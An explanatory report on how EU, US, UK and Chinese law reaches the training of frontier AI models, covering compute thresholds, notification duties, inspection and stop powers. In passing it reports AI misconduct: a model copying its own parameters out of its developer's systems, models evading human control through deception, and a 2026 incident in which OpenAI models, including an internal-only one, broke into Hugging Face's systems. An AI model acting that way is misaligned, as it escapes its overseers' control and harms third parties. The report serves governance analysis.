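# How AI laws in the EU, US, UK and China treat the training of advanced models

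## What the training stage is and how a law can reach it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Its developer trains it by running a program that adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model fits a large body of data better and better. A training run is one continuous computation of this kind. For a frontier model, it uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

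Most AI law begins to apply after training, when a company offers the model, or a product built on it, to people outside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to product law, which assumes that a maker develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from outsiders using it. Neither assumption fits frontier models well, because a developer's own staff can be using a highly capable model every day for months before any customer sees it.

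### One model from plan to release

Suppose a company plans to train a trillion-parameter model for four months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, sets out what a developer knows at each point before training starts. Three to twelve months before the start, the company is securing chips and data-centre space. It has design concepts, an approximate parameter count and a ceiling on the computation available, so a regulator who asked would learn little more than that a large run was likely. One to three months before the start, engineers settle the architecture and the amount of data. About two to six weeks before it, they train small versions to see how performance changes with size, which turns their guess about computation into a tested estimate.

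Then the company commits the chips and fixes the configuration. Erben and colleagues think this is the best moment for a first notice to the state, because the estimate is firm and most of the money is still unspent. A regulator could obtain the number and type of chips, the planned duration and the reasoning behind the estimate. It could not yet learn what the model can do, because the model has not been trained. The window is also short, with the study's figures ranging from a few days to four weeks before training.

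Pre-training is the large first run that builds a model's general abilities. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict the next one. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at that point in training. A checkpoint is an unfinished but working model, so a regulator with access to one could test its abilities instead of reading plans. The results may understate the final model's abilities, because later training adds skills. Erben and colleagues mention that a regulator could still require the developer to predict later test scores from these early results. If the predictions are badly wrong, the developer does not understand its own model very well, and the regulator might then impose further requirements.

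Post-training follows pre-training and shapes the model's behaviour and particular skills. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on tasks where a program rewards success (reinforcement learning). Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests at this stage, and they also gain much of their skill at programming or multi-step work. An examiner who saw only the pre-trained model would therefore miss the refusals and much of the skill.

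The company may now use the model in-house, which is called internal deployment. This can precede release by months or replace it. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can write experimental code and launch training runs. A regulator could in principle learn what tasks the model performs, with what permissions, and what has gone wrong, but in practice the company is almost the only source of this information. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives, and with drug companies, which must give the US regulator their trial protocols before and during testing.

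Once a model is released, customers, academics and competitors test it, and information about it becomes plentiful. By then its training is over, and if the company has published the parameters, nobody can recall them.

A rule tied to release therefore covers none of the training run, and it never applies if the company never releases the model. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and parameters on request, and would ban deployment by those who refuse. But it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. On Kwon and Casper's reading, a company that kept its model in-house could refuse these requests for years without triggering the ban.

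Better definitions would help. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases one could read "deploy" to cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. But the date of deployment can still be unclear, because a company can move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it every day.

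### Notice, inspection and order

A state can have three powers over a training run: to be told about it (notice), to examine it (inspection), and to require the developer to change or stop it (order).

An official inspecting a developer might read its documents, test a checkpoint, or enter the data centre. The depth of inspection matters when the developer has a reason to mislead. Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator with only documents can compare one set of figures with another but cannot rule out fraud. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware.

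The other powers depend on notice, even though it looks like the weakest of them, because an official who may demand any document must still know whom to ask and about what. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which the regulator needs certain facts, such as how much computation a company has used, to establish its authority over the company, but cannot compel the company to disclose them until that authority is established. Governments could get around this without relying on the developer's honesty by requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keeping a map of big chip clusters, or protecting employees who report an undeclared training run. Most of these measures need cooperation across borders, since a model can be trained in one country and sold in another.

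A law can require a developer to assess risks, secure its systems and keep records during training without giving any official the power to interrupt the training. In the European Union, for example, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and they expect providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks continuously from then on. A company that neglected this in the second month of a run could already be in breach of its obligations, but an official could make it stop the run only if a separate provision gave them that power.

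Duties without powers still give a company's safety staff a rule to cite and the state grounds for a later penalty. But that penalty does little about a harm that occurs during the training run, such as theft of the parameters.

### Why the trigger is an amount of computation

Legislators who want to regulate training need a way to identify the runs that matter before anyone can test the resulting models. They usually use the total computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Erben and colleagues give several reasons for this choice. Developers can estimate the figure while planning a run, and outsiders can check it against chips and electricity use without seeing trade secrets. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. More computation also costs more, so a high threshold exempts universities and small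 firms. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the main US threshold is 10^26.

For the most common design, a large "dense" language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (one multiplication and one addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the program works out how to correct the parameters.

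Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This run is above the European line and below the American one. Now take the trillion-parameter model from before, with 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The run ends above both thresholds. If it lasts 120 days at a steady pace, it passes 10^25 on day 10 and 10^26 on day 100. A rule that required notice only after the run crossed the threshold would therefore require it early in the run under the lower threshold and near the end under the higher one, although the developer could have calculated the total before training began.

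The arithmetic is approximate, and the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would make no difference for the smaller model but could matter for the larger one, because 30% less than 1.2 × 10^26 is 8.4 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold.

Developers can also count operations from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The Commission's examples assume that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. On those figures, the trillion-parameter run needs about 23,400 chips for its 120 days. An installation of that size is hard to hide, though Erben and colleagues note that a determined developer might split the work among several cloud companies. They also note that the two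 methods can legitimately differ by a factor of two, so small discrepancies are poor evidence of cheating.

### Where the measure fails

The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Computation predicts fairly well how accurately a model will guess the next token. It predicts performance on any single task much less reliably, which is a problem for a regulator worried about a specific one, such as helping with biological weapons.

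Efficiency is a larger problem, because better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation each year. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), published by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives a best guess that the computation needed falls tenfold a year. It gives an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold and calls the evidence shoddy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate. At Ho's tenfold rate, a developer could match the performance of the smaller model above, which used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with less than 10^25 FLOP after about seven months. At twofold it would take nearly two years, and at fiftyfold about four months.

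Meanwhile, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A fixed threshold therefore captures more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing efficient new ones. Erben and colleagues were more concerned about the first problem. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, and they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26.

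Both lines also date from the end of the period when developers were scaling up pre-training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* places that period between 2018 and 2023, when OpenAI increased pre-training about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Since then developers have put more of their effort into post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently received about 100 times as much computation in pre-training as in post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. GPT-5 probably used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still did better on coding and search. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's total training computation to rise again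 once the company learned to run post-training at a larger scale.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, creates another gap. The European Commission's guidelines do not require a developer to count the computation used to train the large model toward the small model's total. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. A company that kept the large model in-house and sold only the small one could report the small model's computation alone.

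Computation used after training also affects what a model can do. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a threshold may match one above it if its user lets it compute for longer on each question. The gains from many techniques for using this extra computation level off, which limits the effect. The paper suggests that laws could keep a high threshold for pre-training and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use the extra computation well.

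Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points but reply that a threshold was never meant to be decisive by itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That seems right, and how much the errors matter depends on which power the threshold triggers. A false alarm creates only some paperwork if the company just has to send a notice, but it could idle thousands of chips for weeks if training had to halt automatically. Missing a model is the worse error at this stage, because a regulator has little other information before training begins.

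For the European Union, this report examines the AI Act's duty to notify the Commission of models above the Act's threshold. For the United States, it examines the training reports that Executive Order 14110 required until its revocation in January 2025, and the rules now in force. For the United Kingdom, it examines voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute, a government body, and for China, the security assessment that certain public AI services must pass before launch.

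## The EU AI Act: notice of a planned training run and the Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act classes the most capable models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and attaches extra duties to them. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to match the most advanced models' capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider can show otherwise. The Commission may change this threshold or add benchmarks through secondary legislation.

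### Two weeks from when the developer knows

Article 52 gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Because of those last words, the duty arises when a run is planned rather than partway through it. Recital 112, in the Act's preamble, explains that developers allocate chips well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Early notice also lets the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, prepare for the release. This matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's parameters.

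The Act does not define when a developer "knows" that a model will cross the computation threshold, and a company that reserves a data centre a year ahead already has a fair idea. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tied the date to an estimate of total computation, which it wants providers to make before the large pre-training run. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 FLOP then has two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, the provider should keep tracking the total, including later fine-tuning, and notify the Commission once it expects to cross the threshold.

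Suppose the company planning the trillion-parameter run described earlier, which uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over 120 days, fixes its plan on Monday 1 March 2027 and starts the run on 10 March. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets out procedures for enforcing the Act, the two-week period begins on the first working day after the plan is fixed, so it runs from 2 to 15 March.

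| Date | Day of the run | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | – | The company fixes its plan and its estimate |
| 10 March | 1 | The run starts, and with it the model's lifecycle |
| 15 March | 6 | Last day for the notice |
| 19 March | 10 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 12 April | 34 | Last day for a signatory of the Code of Practice to confirm its safety framework, if it sent the notice on 15 March |
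| 7 July | 120 | The run ends |

The company can therefore train for five days before it has to notify the Commission. Article 52 also requires notice "without delay", which would count against a company that waited on purpose. But the Act sets no waiting period, and the company needs no permission to start training. If the notice period began only when the run crossed the threshold, the notice would be due in early April, after about a fifth of the run.

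Under the guidelines, the notice should give the estimated computation to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it. The guidelines do not list the start date, the location of the chips or the abilities the provider expects the model to have.

A provider that contests the classification has to reveal much more. It bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also strongly advises including the architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. Planned safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a model with such capabilities still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. A better argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced, which should become easier to show for models just above 10^25 FLOP as newer models surpass them. The provider's duties continue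 while the Commission decides, and a provider that wins must notify again if the facts change substantially.

If a provider does not notify the Commission but the Commission learns of the model another way, it may designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the provider. A company that retrains another developer's systemic-risk model may also have to notify the Commission, generally when the retraining uses more than a third of the original training computation.

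### Duties while the run continues

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission expects providers to do this throughout the model's lifecycle. It counts theft of the parameters as a serious incident, including cases where the model itself copies them out of the provider's systems, so a theft partway through training would call for a report.

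However, under the same guidelines, these obligations apply from the moment the model meets the condition in Article 51, and the run in the example passes 10^25 FLOP only on 19 March. A company could argue that until then it only had to notify the Commission. In this example, that would delay the other obligations by nine days. If a run ended at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same argument would exempt the first nine-tenths of training from them.

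The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns Article 55 into specific commitments. In its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask signatories to run lighter evaluations at trigger points chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of time or computation or at a new stage of development. Automated tests are enough for these evaluations. The company must also carry out a full assessment, at least before release, in which it identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and repeats the process if they are not.

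Measure 4.2 of the Code comes closest to restricting training. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each signatory judges this for itself, using its own criteria. These are usually tiers of capability with a safety margin, and the signatory justifies them in its safety framework. It must also state there whether governments have any influence on the decision to proceed, and it may answer that they have none. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles that signatories must assign within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Separating these roles should make it harder for the team that wants to continue a run to be the only judge of its risks, but the company remains responsible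 for all four.

The AI Office receives the framework within five business days of its confirmation. The framework must include the company's estimates of when a model will exceed the highest risk tier that its models have reached so far. Officials may learn more about coming runs from these estimates than from the Article 52 notice. The company submits the detailed case for a particular model's safety in a separate report before release, when training may be over.

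The Code is voluntary, although most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission). A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show how it does so, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that these companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

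### Whether the Act applies before release

All of this assumes that the Act binds developers before they release a model, but several provisions suggest it does not. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they reach the market, and Recital 25 confirms that the exclusion covers product development as well as pure science. Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market out of the definition of a general-purpose model. Placing on the market means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A provider is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market. On a literal reading, a company in the middle of its first training run is not a provider and has nothing to notify. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (April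 2025) listed the Act's relevance during development among the points that left companies uncertain.

Article 52 is the main difficulty for the literal reading. It requires providers to give notice once they can foresee that a model will cross the threshold, which achieves little if the duty can arise only after release, when most of the training is over. Recital 112 presents the notice as a way to anticipate releases, and under recital 114 providers should act throughout the model's lifecycle. Recitals cannot override an article, but the notice duty is in an article, and EU courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every provision some practical effect.

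Under the literal reading, Article 52 could still have some effect. For example, a company might sell a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then plan further training that would take it over the threshold. But this example fits recital 112 badly, because the recital is about models that have not yet reached the market.

To resolve this, the Commission looks at the developer's intention. Its guidelines expected notice from companies that were training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. A test based on intention probably reconciles the texts better than the alternatives, but it is a weak basis for supervision because the developer controls the evidence. A company could train a model for its own use, decide at the end to sell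 it, and send its first notice then.

### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment might close part of this gap. California's law expressly covers internal use, but the EU Act does not, so the argument depends on interpretation. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from the Act's rules on AI systems, meaning models together with the software around them. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service, including for the provider's own use in the Union. Companies seldom use a bare model in-house; they connect it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system. Recital 97 then treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. If this is right, a company can place a model on the market without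 supplying it to any customer.

The best counter-argument also comes from Recital 97, which exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines therefore count internal use as placing on the market only if it is essential to such a product or service or affects people's rights. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot would probably count, but it is less clear whether one that only runs experiments for its successor would. Pistillo also leaves open what use "in the Union" requires, though access for staff in a European office might be enough.

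Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law between controlled laboratory work and product development. On this reading, a small model built to study one kind of failure would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits, since some pure science is done on an enormous scale.

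Whether the Act covers models used only in-house became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's technical report, according to which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house, and considers this especially important as AI systems begin to develop their own successors. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The notification does not establish whether the Act covers the internal model, since more than one model took part and a company may report an incident as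 a precaution.

On Pistillo's argument, the Act could apply if OpenAI ran the model with tools as part of a working system and staff in the EU had access to it. Calling the work "research" would not qualify it for the scientific exemption if it also served product development. OpenAI could answer that it was still testing the model, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act. That exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but this exception seems aimed at planned trials and may not cover a break-in.

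Even if Pistillo and Andrš are right about internal deployment, the training before it may fall outside the Act. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external, but finds it unclear whether the article covers all training. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) states more firmly that neither pre-training nor post-training triggers the Act by itself. But if a developer uses an early version in-house and keeps training it, the further training would belong to the lifecycle of a model already on the market, because the Commission's guidelines treat all the later versions as the same model.

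### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, after consulting a board of the member states, if the information it already has is insufficient. The AI Office can also do this to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

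Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may ask for access to the source code, the parameters and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the examiners did.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not limit evaluations to released models, and the guidelines provide for access requests throughout the lifecycle, which in the Commission's view starts with pre-training. On that view, an examiner could ask for a checkpoint during a training run. A developer could resist by arguing that it is not yet a provider.

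Article 93 lists what the Commission may request a provider to do:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU;
- implement mitigation measures, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine. Only a request for mitigation could plausibly apply to an unfinished training run. The first kind of request does not cover the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission could use the third to block a release, but an unreleased model cannot be withdrawn or recalled.

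The word "mitigation" is broad enough to cover changes to training. The Code's examples of safety mitigations include filtering the training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Also, if providers must mitigate risks throughout a model's lifecycle, it would be odd for the Commission to be able to ask for mitigation only at the end.

The condition is harder to meet, because the Commission would need to complete an evaluation and show that a half-trained model, which perhaps nobody in Europe uses, poses a serious risk at Union level. Poor protection against theft of the parameters might qualify. The legislators listed the most drastic measures in Article 93, and all of them concern the market, so a court may well hesitate to read the general word "mitigation" as including a power to halt training. On the Commission's reading of the Act, a request to filter a dataset or improve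 security before continuing looks defensible, but a request to abandon the run looks much less so.

A binding pause could more easily begin with an offer from the developer. Article 93 allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with a provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A company that had offered to stop training at a certain checkpoint until it fixed a problem could then be fined for continuing before the fix.

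In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings and without first carrying out an Article 92 evaluation. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and, at first sight, an infringement of the Act. The regulation gives blocking a release as an example of such a measure, but the list is not exhaustive, so the Commission might try to suspend a training run this way. The developer could object that the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and that a power to stop training goes beyond procedure.

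Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, including a failure to supply information, give access or carry out a requested measure. It must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to act, so it would probably impose any fine long after a four-month run had ended.

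### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions about compliance and use its formal powers only if these fail. The European Commission also encourages informal cooperation during training, so officials may learn more about a run than the formal notice contains. The Commission said before August that the AI Office had built the structures and skills it needed for enforcement. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, and it considers any contracts they have had with the provider in the previous 12 months when assessing their independence.

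The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission could assess models and require providers to reduce risks, and "in extreme cases" could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A recall would achieve nothing for the internal-only model in the Hugging Face break-in, because no copies were on the market.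 The Commission would first have to establish that the Act covered the model, and then rely on requiring the provider to reduce risks.

The AI Office has since begun to consider other ways to examine models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. The name suggests that examiners would work inside the developer's environment, where they might see a model before it finishes training.

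## The United States: the training reports of Executive Order 14110 and the rules since

The United States began collecting reports on the training of frontier models in January 2024, before the EU's notification duty applied, and dropped the requirement a year later. President Joe Biden had ordered the reports in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself impose duties on companies, so Biden had to rely on powers Congress had already granted. The next president could revoke the order without asking Congress.

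### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that work across many contexts and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards against misuse.

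These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- any ongoing or planned training, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Under the first item, companies notified the government of a training run before it began. They reported test results later, because these concerned models they had already developed. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not expressly require them to run the tests.

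The order set provisional thresholds, which the Commerce Department could change. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was lower presumably because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The order also required reports on planned training, so it would have defeated its own purpose if the threshold clause, which referred to a model that "was trained" with this much computation, were read literally to exclude unfinished models.

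Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power if its theoretical maximum reached 10^20 operations a second within one data centre. That is the combined peak speed of about 101,000 H100 chips. A cluster of this size running at half its peak speed would reach 10^26 operations in 23 days. The trillion-parameter run described earlier needs less than a quarter as many chips, so the cluster reports would have given the government no independent check on its developer.

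A separate clause required the department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. These reports would have given the government a source of information about training other than the developer, but only for foreign customers.

### What the Defense Production Act allowed

The order based the developers' reports on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that industry could supply the country's defence. The act lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

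The Act therefore gave broader powers than section 4.2 used. An official with a defence-related reason might have been able to enter a data centre or, if a court accepted that parameters are "property", examine a checkpoint. The inspection power is limited to what is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act.

A power to stop a training run is much harder to find in the Act. Other parts of it let the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put defence contracts first. In theory, the president could reserve a data centre's chips for military work and leave the run without hardware. But the government would need to show a defence need for the chips themselves, and the company could continue the run on other chips. The Act contains no general power to prohibit making a product because it is dangerous.

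The Commerce Department's justification, published in the Federal Register (2024), is also evidence against such a power. The department wanted to know whether American companies were developing enough capable models for the defence industry, whether these were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether adversaries could steal or misuse them. It added that the government might need to stimulate development. A court would have good reason to doubt that a statute for increasing supply authorises an order to abandon a training run.

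### Quarterly reports

In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to turn the duty into a regular reporting system. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the training, security, ownership of the parameters, test results and other safety matters. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days for any follow-up questions. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters.

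Under this rule, a company planning the run that starts on 10 March 2027 would have had to include it in the notice due on 15 January, 54 days before the start. The bureau could have had detailed answers by mid-February. But if the company formed its plan after 15 January, its next notice would not have been due until 15 April, day 37 of the run, with the answers perhaps a month later. The EU's two-week limit requires a notice by day 6, though with much less information. The American rule would have worked better for runs planned long in advance than for late decisions. Like the EU's rule, it left open to dispute when a company has a plan.

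The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The second change would have helped the rule cover developers who spread a training run over several sites.

Companies reported under the order through a mandatory survey, which the bureau sent on 26 January 2024 to those it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau stated in the proposal that it had collected information this way, but it did not name the companies because the Defense Production Act makes such answers confidential. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The early reports on training must therefore have dealt largely with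 plans.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the proposed rule's use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Republican critics argued that Biden was stretching a law about wartime production to regulate a civilian technology, and the party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order as a hindrance to innovation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had anticipated such concerns, presenting the rule as compatible with innovation and as a safeguard against abuses that could threaten global security.

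The complaint about burden looks weak given the bureau's estimate that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The threshold's errors also matter less when crossing it triggers only a report. The legal objection is more serious. A single survey of the industry fits easily within the Act, but an indefinite duty to report safety tests every quarter begins to look like regulation, and no court ruled on whether the Act would authorize it.

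### What the revocation ended

Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked Order 14110 and dozens of others. The revocation is in section 2(ggg), according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The instruction to collect reports, the provisional thresholds and the instruction on cloud companies lapsed at once. Agencies had already acted on the old order, and revoking it did not automatically undo what they had done under other laws. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed senior White House advisers to review with the agencies everything done under Order 14110, and to have any actions that conflicted with the new policy suspended, revised or rescinded.

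The proposed reporting rule bound nobody and needed no repeal, because the department had never made it final. The January 2024 survey drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act, which Trump's orders left untouched, but without Executive Order 14110 or a final rule, companies had no continuing duty to update their answers. A later president could bring the reports back with a new order, as long as Congress keeps the Act's information powers in force.

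### California and New York

With the federal duty gone, state laws come closest to regulating training. California nearly adopted a much stronger one in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the bill defined to include stopping training. The developer would have controlled the shutdown, but the state's Attorney General could have sought an injunction.

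Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but a less convincing reason to have no shutdown requirement for the large models.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely.

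| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (New York, from January 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Steps required before each run | Security, safety protocol, shutdown capability | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
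| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations, where there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The computation for the trillion-parameter run would cost about $135 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The maximum fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would then have been about $13.5 million, compared with $1 million under the laws that passed.

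SB 53 still applies to a company during training. It defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The company in the example would be a frontier developer from the first day of its run, although it would not pass the threshold until day 100. The EU Act is less clear, because a company can argue that it is not a provider until it releases something.

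The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

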